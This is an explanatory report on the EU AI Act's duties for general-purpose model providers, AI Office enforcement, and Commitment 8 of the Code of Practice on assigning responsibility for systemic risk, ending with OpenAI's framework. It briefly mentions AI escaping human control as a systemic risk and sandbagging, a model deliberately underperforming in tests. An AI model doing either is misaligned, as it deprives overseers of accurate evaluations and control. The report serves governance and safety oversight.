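# Governance of general-purpose AI providers under the EU AI Office, and how ready firms are for its supervision

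## What the AI Act asks of model providers and who supervises them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), it entered into force on 1 August 2024 and its provisions apply in stages.

Most of the Act deals with finished AI products, which it calls AI systems. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses; the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts job applicants' CVs as an example. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to transparency rules, and most other products face no requirements under the Act. Chapter V sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the large trained models on which many of these products run. The European Commission,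 the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce that chapter through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

### Models, systems and providers

The Act treats a model as a component of an AI system, which is the product people use. The European Commission, quoting Recital 97 in its answers to stakeholders' questions, says that models are essential parts of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model becomes a system only when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, OpenAI's GPT models are models in this sense, while ChatGPT, which adds a chat window, user accounts and other software, is a system. An AI agent, meaning software that takes in information from its environment and then acts, is also a system and typically contains a general-purpose model, so the Act's rules for models and for systems both apply to it.

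Article 3 of the amended AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition applies however the company releases the model. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping until they reach the market.

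A provider is the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A contractor that trains a model released under a client's name is not the provider. Giving a model away also counts as placing it on the market, and the Act applies equally to companies based outside the EU.

"Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers includes access through an API (which lets other software send requests to the model), a download, a cloud service, or the company's own app. It also includes a model that the company runs only internally, if that internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company therefore still has the duties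 if it offers its model only as part of its own product.

Under Article 3, a company that builds an AI system on a model is a downstream provider, even if it made the model itself. Many companies are therefore both model providers and downstream providers. OpenAI, for example, is the provider of its GPT models and the downstream provider of ChatGPT.

### Two classes of model

The Act sets no numerical threshold for when a model is general-purpose. The Commission set one in its guidelines, which *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a list on a Portuguese government site, records as published on 18 July 2025. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable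 numbers inside a model, on a large dataset takes roughly that many operations.

This figure is only indicative. The rules may not apply to a model above it that lacks generality, and they may cover a smaller model that is versatile enough. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that disagrees with the figure should expect to argue its case.

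The Act itself sets the threshold for the upper class at 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. Under Article 51, a model above 10^25 is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model with such capabilities is a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties.

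Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies and products that use the model. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples of cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

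Compute is a convenient threshold because a company can calculate it before the model exists, whereas capability can only be tested afterwards. But it is a crude measure of capability, because better training methods can produce a very capable model with less compute. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission mentions a model's autonomy and its use of tools as factors that can be decisive. It must also adjust the threshold through secondary legislation when technical progress makes that necessary.

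### The duty to notify

A provider whose model reaches the upper class must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. The two weeks start when the model meets the condition for that class or when it becomes known that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which shows the Act as of 27 July 2026. A company that knows a training run will pass 10^25 operations must therefore notify the Commission before the run reaches that threshold, quite possibly months before release.

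Article 52 ties the duty to high-impact capabilities, and training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission's summary of the article lists both as triggers, while its *General FAQ* mentions only the compute threshold. A provider with a highly capable model just under that threshold would be unwise to rely on the FAQ alone.

The provider can contest the classification in its notification. It must show that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the European Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, it treats the provider as bound from the moment the model met the threshold. Contesting the classification therefore does not delay the duties, and a provider that puts off its safety work until the Commission decides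 risks having breached them if the Commission rejects its arguments.

If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model when it should have, the Commission can still designate the model as one with systemic risk once it learns of it. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation, giving new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider can ask again six months later. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

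### The duties

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Article 54 applies to providers from outside the EU, and Article 55 to providers of models with systemic risk.

- Article 53(1)(a): the provider keeps technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation up to date and gives it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
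- Article 53(1)(b): the provider gives companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties.
- Article 53(1)(c): the provider adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rightholders' reservations.
- Article 53(1)(d): the provider publishes a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.
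- Article 53(3): the provider cooperates with the Commission and national authorities as necessary.
- Article 54: a provider from outside the EU appoints, before release, a representative inside the EU who checks the documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and deals with the authorities.
- Article 55(1)(a): the provider evaluates the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail or misbehave.
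- Article 55(1)(b): the provider assesses and reduces systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use.
- Article 55(1)(c): the provider tracks serious incidents and reports them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities without undue delay.
- Article 55(1)(d): the provider protects the model and the physical infrastructure behind it with adequate cybersecurity.

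Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative if they meet two conditions. The licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

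The Act is less clear about how far back into a model's development the Article 55 duties reach. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from development, and Article 52 can require a notification while the model is still being trained. Both provisions count against reading Article 2(8) as exempting providers from every duty until release.

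None of these articles requires a board committee, a chief risk officer or any other specific post or body. The European Commission confirms in its answers that the Act does not require any particular form of internal governance, although providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system that sets out staff responsibilities. The Code sets out more detailed expectations for providers of general-purpose models.

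### What the Code is, and what following it proves

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that turns the Act's brief duties into specific measures. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, as PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice* reported. Article 56 of the Act makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating such codes. The Office may invite model providers and national authorities to help draft them, and civil society, industry, academia and downstream providers may support the work.

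The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters cover duties under Article 53. The safety and security chapter covers duties under Article 55, so it matters only to providers of models with systemic risk. Article 56 allows other providers to limit their commitment to the Article 53 duties. A provider that signs the Code, or one or more of its chapters, is a signatory. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports, in an answer about the change of August 2026, that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it.

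Following the Code is good evidence of compliance, but not proof. *Article 53* allows providers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one enjoys a "presumption of conformity" for the duties it covers, which means the authority must presume that the provider complies unless it finds evidence to the contrary. A code carries no such presumption, so the Commission can accept the Code as a sound method and still find that a signatory applied it badly, or that the Act required more in a particular case. Article 55 sets the same rule for the duties on systemic risk.

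A provider that uses neither the Code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Signing the Code does not change a provider's underlying duties, but it can make compliance easier to demonstrate. A signatory of a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate mainly has to show that it followed the code, whereas a company outside it must first persuade the Commission that its own method is good enough.

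### The timetable

The duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year the AI Office offered to work closely with providers, especially those that had signed the Code. It promised to presume good faith if a signatory had not yet implemented every commitment, and not to treat the signatory as having broken the Code. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026. From that date the Commission can demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

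Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so one company can have different deadlines for different models. If it released one model in spring 2025 and another that autumn, the Commission can already enforce the duties for the newer model, but the company has another year to bring the older one into compliance.

| Date | What happens |
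|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus, which amends the Act, enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |
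| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems begin, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products begin, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The Omnibus, a July 2026 law that simplifies parts of the AI Act, has caused some confusion about these dates. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It set new dates for high-risk systems, which the European Commission gives in its press release, but kept the enforcement date for model providers at 2 August 2026.

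The official reasons for the delay help explain the difference. Recital 2 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards for high-risk systems and to national governments that were slow to set up their authorities and the bodies that certify products. The rules for models depended less on either, because providers had had the Code for a year and their supervisor was the Commission.

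### The supervisors and their advisers

The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal personality. Article 3 defines it as a function of the Commission, and the Act's references to the Office legally mean the Commission. AI Office staff read the documents and talk to the companies, but the Commission makes any formal decision against a provider. Only the Commission can enforce Chapter V, so a provider does not face 27 national regulators on its duties as a model provider.

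By August 2026, the Office had already spent a year receiving information from providers of the most advanced models and holding technical compliance dialogues, which are informal exchanges about how providers assess and reduce systemic risk. The European Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and expects to intensify them, but formal powers are available where dialogue is not enough.

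National authorities have a larger role in supervising AI systems than models. According to the Commission's press release, the AI Office enforces the bans and the transparency rules for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces them for systems that EU institutions use, and national authorities do so for other systems. ChatGPT would therefore fall to the AI Office, while a different company's chatbot on the same OpenAI model would normally fall to a national authority. If that authority needs the model's technical documentation for its work, it can ask the AI Office to request it. The Commission cautions that effective enforcement also depends on governments designating these authorities properly and giving them adequate resources.

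Several advisory bodies surround the supervisors:

- The European Artificial Intelligence Board, or AI Board, brings together representatives of the member states. It advises the Commission and helps to monitor whether codes of practice achieve their aims.
- The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts and had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. It can send the Commission a qualified alert about a model, which may lead the Commission to designate that model as one with systemic risk.
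- The lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford who works on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. He supports the Office's work on general-purpose models, including testing and evaluation.
- The Advisory Forum gives industry, small companies, civil society and academia a place to advise the Board and the Commission.

None of them can fine a provider or order it to change a model. The Scientific Panel comes closest to direct influence, because its alerts can start a designation, but the Commission makes the decision.

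The AI Office also accepts reports from people outside the supervisory bodies. People who work with providers can report possible violations securely through the Whistleblower Tool. Companies that build on another company's model can report alleged infringements by its provider through a dedicated channel, and the Office promises them confidentiality. For example, a downstream provider that never received the documentation it needs under Article 53 can complain directly to the Office.

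## Who inside a company must answer for systemic risk: Commitment 8 of the Code

The AI Act lets providers choose their own internal organisation, so the closest thing to an official model of governance is in the Code. Commitment 8, one of ten in the Code's safety and security chapter, covers who is responsible for which parts of managing systemic risk, what resources they have, and whether staff can object to a decision. The chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, a group the European Commission describes as small. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* reports that the Commission and the AI Board have found the Code adequate, so a signatory that follows Commitment 8 is using a method its supervisor has accepted in principle.

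The *Code of Practice* (2025) divides Commitment 8 into three measures. Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to define and allocate responsibilities, Measure 8.2 to give appropriate resources to the people who hold them, and Measure 8.3 to promote a healthy risk culture. The signatory describes the allocation in its Safety and Security Framework, its standing document on systemic risk.

### A general rule and a detailed model

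Measure 8.1 lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A signatory must allocate them across the levels of its organisation in a way that suits its structure and complexity. The levels are the body that supervises management, the executives, the operational teams, and any internal or external auditors.

The measure then describes a more specific arrangement, with a board committee and senior posts. A signatory that adopts all of it, as appropriate for the risks from its models, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. The board committee and the independent risk executive appear only in this arrangement, so a signatory without them has not automatically broken the Code. It must still show that its own arrangement defines responsibilities clearly at every level.

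This presumption applies only to whether a company followed Measure 8.1. Only harmonised standards provide a presumption of conformity with the Act, although *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) states that compliance with the Code does too.

### The four responsibilities

Oversight means supervising the company's whole process for assessing and reducing systemic risk. Under the detailed model, this is the job of a committee of "the management body in its supervisory function", such as a risk or audit committee, or of one or more suitable independent bodies. In a German company, the supervisory board performs that function while a separate management board runs the business. In most British and American companies, a single board has both functions, and the non-executive directors do much of the supervising. The committee has to find out whether the company's procedures are good enough and whether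 executives follow them, but it does not need to test models itself. It could, for example, question the executives about a release that went ahead despite a worrying test result, though an executive who approved that release would be a poor choice to lead the questioning.

Ownership of systemic risk means managing the risk itself, including the response to serious incidents. The Code assigns this responsibility to executives who also run the activities that may create systemic risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. These executives delegate parts of it to operational managers, so one manager might be responsible for a field of research and another for a product. In a complex company, responsibility can be delegated through several levels.

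There is a case for making research managers responsible for the risk, even though they have the strongest reasons to release a model. They make the decisions that create the risk, such as how much to train a model and which tools to connect to it, and they can change those decisions. If a separate safety department owned the risk, research managers could treat it as somebody else's problem.

At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer or a vice president for the Safety and Security Framework, is responsible for support and monitoring. This executive helps the owners manage the risk, conducts risk assessments and monitors whether the process works. The executive must not also be responsible for core business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. This is the Code's only explicit ban on combining roles. A head of research who also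 monitored the risk would have a conflict of interest, because bad test results could delay her own release.

The ban depends on the executive's responsibilities, so a chief risk officer can comply while reporting to the chief executive. This leaves a weakness because the chief executive is also ultimately responsible for research and may control the risk officer's pay and career. A direct line to the board committee would help, although Measure 8.1 does not expressly require one for this executive.

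Assurance means giving the supervisory body a reliable opinion on whether the process is adequate. A chief audit executive, a head of internal audit or a relevant sub-committee can hold this responsibility, supported by an internal audit function or its equivalent and, where appropriate, by outside auditors. For example, an auditor might pick three past releases and check whether the test results reached the person who approved each one, and whether the promised safeguards were in place at release. A chief risk officer who did this work would be reviewing her own risk assessments.

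Measure 8.1 does not expressly forbid that last combination. The argument against it is that assurance is meant to give the board an opinion from somebody who did not do the work. The Code accepts some overlap in smaller companies, where the supervisory body can combine oversight with assurance by carrying out the periodic review itself.

### Resources and risk culture

A chief risk officer needs staff and access to the model to monitor systemic risk effectively. Measure 8.2 therefore requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. These resources must be appropriate for the systemic risks from the company's models, but the measure sets no minimum budget or number of staff.

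Computing power for risk testing deserves more attention than most companies would give it. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities can mean running it thousands of times, often on the same chips research and product teams want. If testers have to ask the head of research for time on those chips, a busy training schedule can cut the tests short. A company can avoid this by reserving computing time for tests in advance and letting the risk executive control it.

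Measure 8.3 deals with how people behave once they have the responsibilities and the resources. The people in charge of systemic risk should take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it, and the Code gives seven examples of signs that a company has a healthy risk culture:

- Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the Safety and Security Framework clearly to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
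- Incentives and sufficient independence discourage the staff who assess risk from taking too much of it, and encourage unbiased assessments.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the Framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
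- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

A company therefore does not break the Code merely by not running an anonymous survey. But some of these signs are easy for an outsider to check. A lack of reports through an internal channel over two years could mean that nobody had concerns or that nobody trusted the channel, and an anonymous survey would help distinguish between the two.

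The example on retaliation is the most detailed, covering dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and hostile working conditions. Someone who reports information needs reasonable grounds to believe it is true, but does not have to prove it. Suppose an engineer concludes from company records that her company ran its safety tests on an older, weaker version of a model than the one it released. If she reports this to the AI Office in good faith, retaliating against her would count against the company even if she had misread the records.

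The wording is less clear about an engineer who goes to a newspaper. In "publishing or providing" information "to competent authorities", the last phrase could limit both verbs or only the second. The wording also does not mention a person who complains only to her own manager, although the examples on open challenge and internal reporting largely cover such complaints.

EU whistleblower law applies whether or not a company has signed the Code. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act, and the directive requires private companies with at least 50 workers to set up internal reporting channels. These rules may offer less protection to a researcher who works in San Francisco under an American contract, so a company promise that covers the whole workforce could matter more to her.

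Financial supervisors have long discussed whether they should concern themselves with firms' culture. In discussions that Starling Insights summarised, many participants saw culture as a precursor to misconduct and consumer harm, while others said that culture and governance influence each other. These are practitioners' opinions and do not show that any particular measure improves a company's culture. But they give a reason to read Measures 8.1 and 8.3 together, because a board committee learns little if staff are afraid to report bad news to the executives who brief it.

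### The Commission's study of October 2026

On 28 October 2026, DG CONNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study on how to interpret Commitment 8. The study covers all three measures but concentrates on Measure 8.1, on the grounds that it needs clarification most. It also considers what providers should prioritise when implementing the Code.

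The study uses three standard methods of legal interpretation. Literal interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words. In Measure 8.1, for instance, "must not" makes separating the risk executive from research a firm condition of the presumption, whereas Measure 8.3 lists its signs of a healthy culture as examples. Systematic interpretation draws on the surrounding text and related law. EU banking law also uses the phrase "management body in its supervisory function", so a lawyer could look there for its meaning. Teleological interpretation is based on the purpose of a rule, and it supports keeping auditors away from the work they audit even where the text does not address this.

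The study also applies general principles of EU law, above all proportionality and *effet utile*. Proportionality means that a rule should impose no heavier burden than its aim requires. *Effet utile*, French for "useful effect", means that lawyers should prefer a reading that gives a provision practical force over one that gives it none. The principles can conflict. Proportionality may favour a light arrangement for a small company, while *effet utile* counts against one so light that nobody really checks the head of research.

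After the legal analysis, the study compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It then uses both to recommend implementation priorities for each of the three measures and provide a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

The catalogue of the EU's Publications Office lists DG CONNECT as the study's author and names no individuals. It describes the study as legal research with practical recommendations. These recommendations should not be treated as Commission policy, since the study is neither a Commission decision nor formal guidelines. A signatory can sensibly use the checklist to prepare for questions from the AI Office, because DG CONNECT is the Office's parent department. But completing the checklist does not create the presumption in Measure 8.1, which depends on the text of the Code.

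The study also describes what the measures require of "providers", but the Code addresses signatories. A provider that has not signed the safety and security chapter has made none of these commitments.

### The "three lines" model

The four responsibilities in Commitment 8 correspond closely to the "three lines" model that large banks have used for years, although the Commitment does not use the name. In this model, also known as the three lines of defence, the people who take a risk manage it first, a separate risk function monitors them, and internal audit checks both. The board oversees all three. The Institute of Internal Auditors helped to popularise the model in 2013 and revised it in 2020.

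| Position | In a bank | Under Measure 8.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First line | The lending or trading unit manages the risks it takes | The head of research or product owns the risk |
| Second line | An independent risk department monitors the unit | A chief risk officer supports and monitors the process |
| Third line | Internal audit checks both | A head of internal audit provides assurance |
| Above the lines | The board supervises management | A board committee or an independent body oversees the process |

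Bank regulators have written this division into their standards. In the United States, guidelines from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) set out separate roles for front line units, independent risk management and internal audit at certain large banks. *Corporate governance* (2026), a set of principles for banks from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), covers the responsibilities of the board and senior management, the role of risk and control functions, and pay. Pay also matters for Measure 8.3, because a researcher whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to play down a bad result.

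The Commission itself uses the three lines of defence model to manage the EU's financial operations. Under Commission Decision 2025/369, available on EUR-Lex, the departments that run the operations form the first line, and an independent Chief Risk Officer forms the second.

Health care uses parts of the scheme too. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care advises health organisations to assign every risk to a "risk owner" and to encourage staff and patients to report risks. The American Society for Health Care Risk Management (ASHRM, 2024) lists board oversight, operating structures and a desired culture among the principles of enterprise risk management. The Australian risk owner both manages and monitors the risk, whereas Measure 8.1 of the Code assigns monitoring to an executive outside the business that creates the risk.

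UK financial rules go further than Measure 8.1 by making senior managers personally accountable to regulators. A firm regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) must assign each prescribed responsibility that applies to it to one or more of these managers. The Code creates no comparable personal liability. A chief risk officer who neglects the job answers to her employer, and any fine from the Commission falls on the provider.

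The governance model's long use in banking is a reason to take it seriously, but does not show that it will work equally well for AI. A bank's risk department can often compare its estimates with years of data on loans that borrowers failed to repay. An AI developer has no such record of AI models helping people build biological weapons. Its risk executive can check whether the company followed its procedures, but will find it much harder to show that its risk estimates were right.

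### An example: a developer with 300 employees

A hypothetical company of 300 people has trained a model with systemic risk and signed the Code's safety and security chapter. Its head of research runs training and approves releases. A team of six tests models for dangerous capabilities, and the team's manager reports to the head of research. The board discusses major launches, but no director is specifically responsible for systemic risk. The company has no internal audit.

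The Code relaxes Measure 8.1 for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and for small mid-caps (SMCs), the next size up. In EU law, an SME has fewer than 250 employees, so this company is too big to be one. A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees, and either an annual turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. A young developer with little revenue can therefore qualify even if it has raised a lot of money from investors. If a larger group controls the company, the group's figures count as well.

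| Responsibility | The company now | Code's model for a small mid-cap | Code's model for a larger company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board discusses launches, but no director has the task | One member of the supervisory body can have the main responsibility | A board committee or one or more independent bodies |
| Ownership | The head of research, by habit | The head of research, with defined tasks for the managers below her | The same |
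| Support and monitoring | A testing team under the head of research | At least one executive with this task | At least one executive with no responsibility for research or products |
| Assurance | Nobody | The supervisory body reviews the process periodically | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

Only the ownership role has a suitable holder. To fill the other roles, the company could ask a non-executive director with relevant experience to oversee systemic risk, and appoint a vice president for the Safety and Security Framework who would also take charge of the testing team. The board could review the whole process every year and hire an outside auditor to help, since directors may not know how to judge a safety test. The company would write all this into its Framework and give the new vice president a budget and reserved computing time.

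The Code leaves unclear whether the head of research at a small mid-cap company can keep the monitoring role. Its general model requires at least one executive for the task and bars that executive from running research or products. The sentence for smaller companies also requires at least one executive but does not repeat the ban. If the ban still applied to them, that sentence would relax almost nothing, so *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should be read to have practical effect, favours letting smaller companies combine the roles. The purpose of the measure supports keeping them separate, because a head of research has the same conflict of interest in a small company as in a large one. A company of 300 people can afford a separate appointment, which would avoid the legal uncertainty.

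Measure 8.1 does not prevent the owner of a risk from approving a release, which is a separate task from monitoring. The problem in this company is that the same person builds the model, controls the team that tests it and makes the final decision on release.

Suppose a test two weeks before a launch suggests that the new model gives more help with biological weapons than the company's own limit allows. The head of research thinks the test result overstates the danger. Under the old arrangement, she could overrule the testers and approve the release without anyone outside her department knowing. Under the new one, the vice president writes a separate assessment, and the chief executive considers both opinions before deciding. The responsible director learns of the disagreement before the launch, and the annual review later covers whether the company handled it as its Framework requires.

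The chief executive might still side with the head of research and be wrong. But the company would have to describe how it made the decision in its Model Report, the document on the model's risks that it gives the AI Office around release. That description would be more convincing if the company had two written opinions and a reasoned decision than if the head of research had approved her own work.

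### Companies that have not signed

A provider that has not signed the safety and security chapter cannot breach Commitment 8 itself, and Article 55 does not mention boards, risk officers or internal audit.

The Code cites Article 55(1) and Recital 114 of the Act as the legal basis for the commitment. The recital states that providers should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks, and gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example. Courts can use a recital to interpret a law, but it creates no duty of its own, so it would be hard to derive an obligation to appoint a chief risk officer from such a general example. It is easier to argue that a company must have *some* arrangement for deciding who assesses the risks and who acts on the results, because without one it could hardly carry out its duties under Article 55.

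The Code also informs the Commission's assessment of the alternative methods that non-signatories adopt, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. The Commission can demand evidence from non-signatories too. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 lets it demand documents and any additional information necessary to demonstrate compliance with Article 55.

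A company that has not signed the Code does not break the law merely by having its head of research conduct every risk assessment alone. But if the Commission found that the assessments had repeatedly dismissed bad test results, the lack of an independent check would support the conclusion that the company had failed to assess its risks properly. The company could instead choose a different safeguard, such as an outside panel with the power to stop a release, and argue that it works better than a chief risk officer. The Act allows this argument, but the company would need evidence for it.

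### Burden on small developers and roles on paper

ACT (2024), a trade association for small technology companies, responded to the first draft of the Code by asking for proportionality measures tailored to SMEs. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, described some provisions of that draft as too complex, inflexible or beyond the Act's requirements, and warned that they would use up limited risk management resources without clear added value. Both comments concern drafts of the whole Code, but the worry about burden also applies to Commitment 8, because an engineer in a company of 80 people who prepares papers for three layers of reviewers has less time to test the model.

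The final text addresses much of this. Very few small companies train models with systemic risk, and those that do can spread the roles over fewer people, with one board member instead of a committee and periodic board reviews instead of an audit department. A company that can pay for a training run above 10^25 operations can probably also afford one executive to monitor the risks.

The Code's reliefs depend on a company's size, but size is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A team of 100 could release a model as capable as one from a company of 5,000. The presumption in Measure 8.1 applies only "as appropriate for the systemic risks" from the company's models, and Measure 8.2 ties resources to the same risks, so a small developer of one of the most capable models should not assume that the lightest arrangement will be enough. However, if a rigid rule forced a company of 80 people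 to have an internal audit department, the company might just give an accountant a second job title, creating the kind of empty post that critics fear.

Large companies can also create risk posts that have little real influence. Lehman Brothers had a chief risk officer and a board committee for finance and risk before it collapsed in 2008. Deloitte's *What's next for bank board risk governance?*, which studies the written charters of bank risk committees, acknowledges that such charters "do not necessarily equate to high performance", but regards thorough public documentation as a likely first step towards accountability. The same limit applies to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI companies' published frameworks on features such as a risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee.

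Even when a company has an active risk officer, its most important choices may stay hidden. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that providers do not have to disclose, as decisions, their choices about what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and proposes a public taxonomy to make these choices visible. GovAI sees a related gap in biological risk, where outsiders have limited insight into how providers monitor new findings and pass them up the organisation.

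The Model Report closes part of this gap for signatories. It must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and a description of how the company decided to proceed. But a company could describe an orderly procedure and leave out that the risk officer's advice never changes anything. Somebody has to check the description against what the company does, which is why Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, say the Code's success depends on the political will and capacity to enforce it.

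The AI Office would learn more if it started with the minutes of the board committee, the computing time that the testing team requested and received, and the risk officer's last few objections to a release, rather than with an organisation chart. If the officer has never objected, the Office could ask for the assessments the officer approved and compare them with the raw test results.

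## The documents a provider prepares: OpenAI and the Code

A provider that signs the Code's safety and security chapter gives the AI Office two main documents, a Safety and Security Framework for the whole company and a Model Report on an individual model. Commitments 1 to 7 and 10 of the *Code of Practice* set out the work and deadlines for these documents.

OpenAI makes a good test case because it has published part of its response to the Code. It describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework. OpenAI (2026) announced the document on 28 May 2026 and said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) followed on 31 July, two days before enforcement began. This short post describes how the company's practices fit the Code,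 but it does not discuss the commitments individually or give test results for any model. For details, readers need the two frameworks.

The Frontier Governance Framework is also OpenAI's compliance document under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which explains some of the framework's wording.

### Identifying and analysing risks

Under Commitment 2, every signatory must consider four risks: large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. It must also look for others, starting from a broad list that includes major accidents and harm to public mental health. For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. For example, a small criminal group might use the model to find unknown flaws in hospital software and attack dozens of hospitals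 at once.

OpenAI covers the same four risks, and its definitions of the cyber and CBRN risks repeat the Code almost word for word. It defines systemic risk as including a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, figures that appear in neither the AI Act nor the Code. OpenAI does not explain in the public text whether it considered other risks, such as harm to mental health, or why it left them out. The Model Report must describe how the company identified its risks, so the AI Office should be able to find out.

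Commitment 3 covers risk analysis. The company gathers general information, such as research and records of past incidents, and tests the model. It then works out how each harm could happen and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be as simple as "moderate" or as precise as a range of probabilities and losses in euros. The company continues monitoring after the model's release.

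The tests must bring out everything the model can do, because a poorly designed test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Testers need suitable tools and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also have to guard against sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. OpenAI similarly treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do.

OpenAI's account departs from the Code most clearly on manipulation. The Code requires tests and an estimate for each identified risk, and manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must include. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand. This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign can involve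 thousands of messages over several months, which a laboratory test cannot easily reproduce, but the Code still requires the tests.

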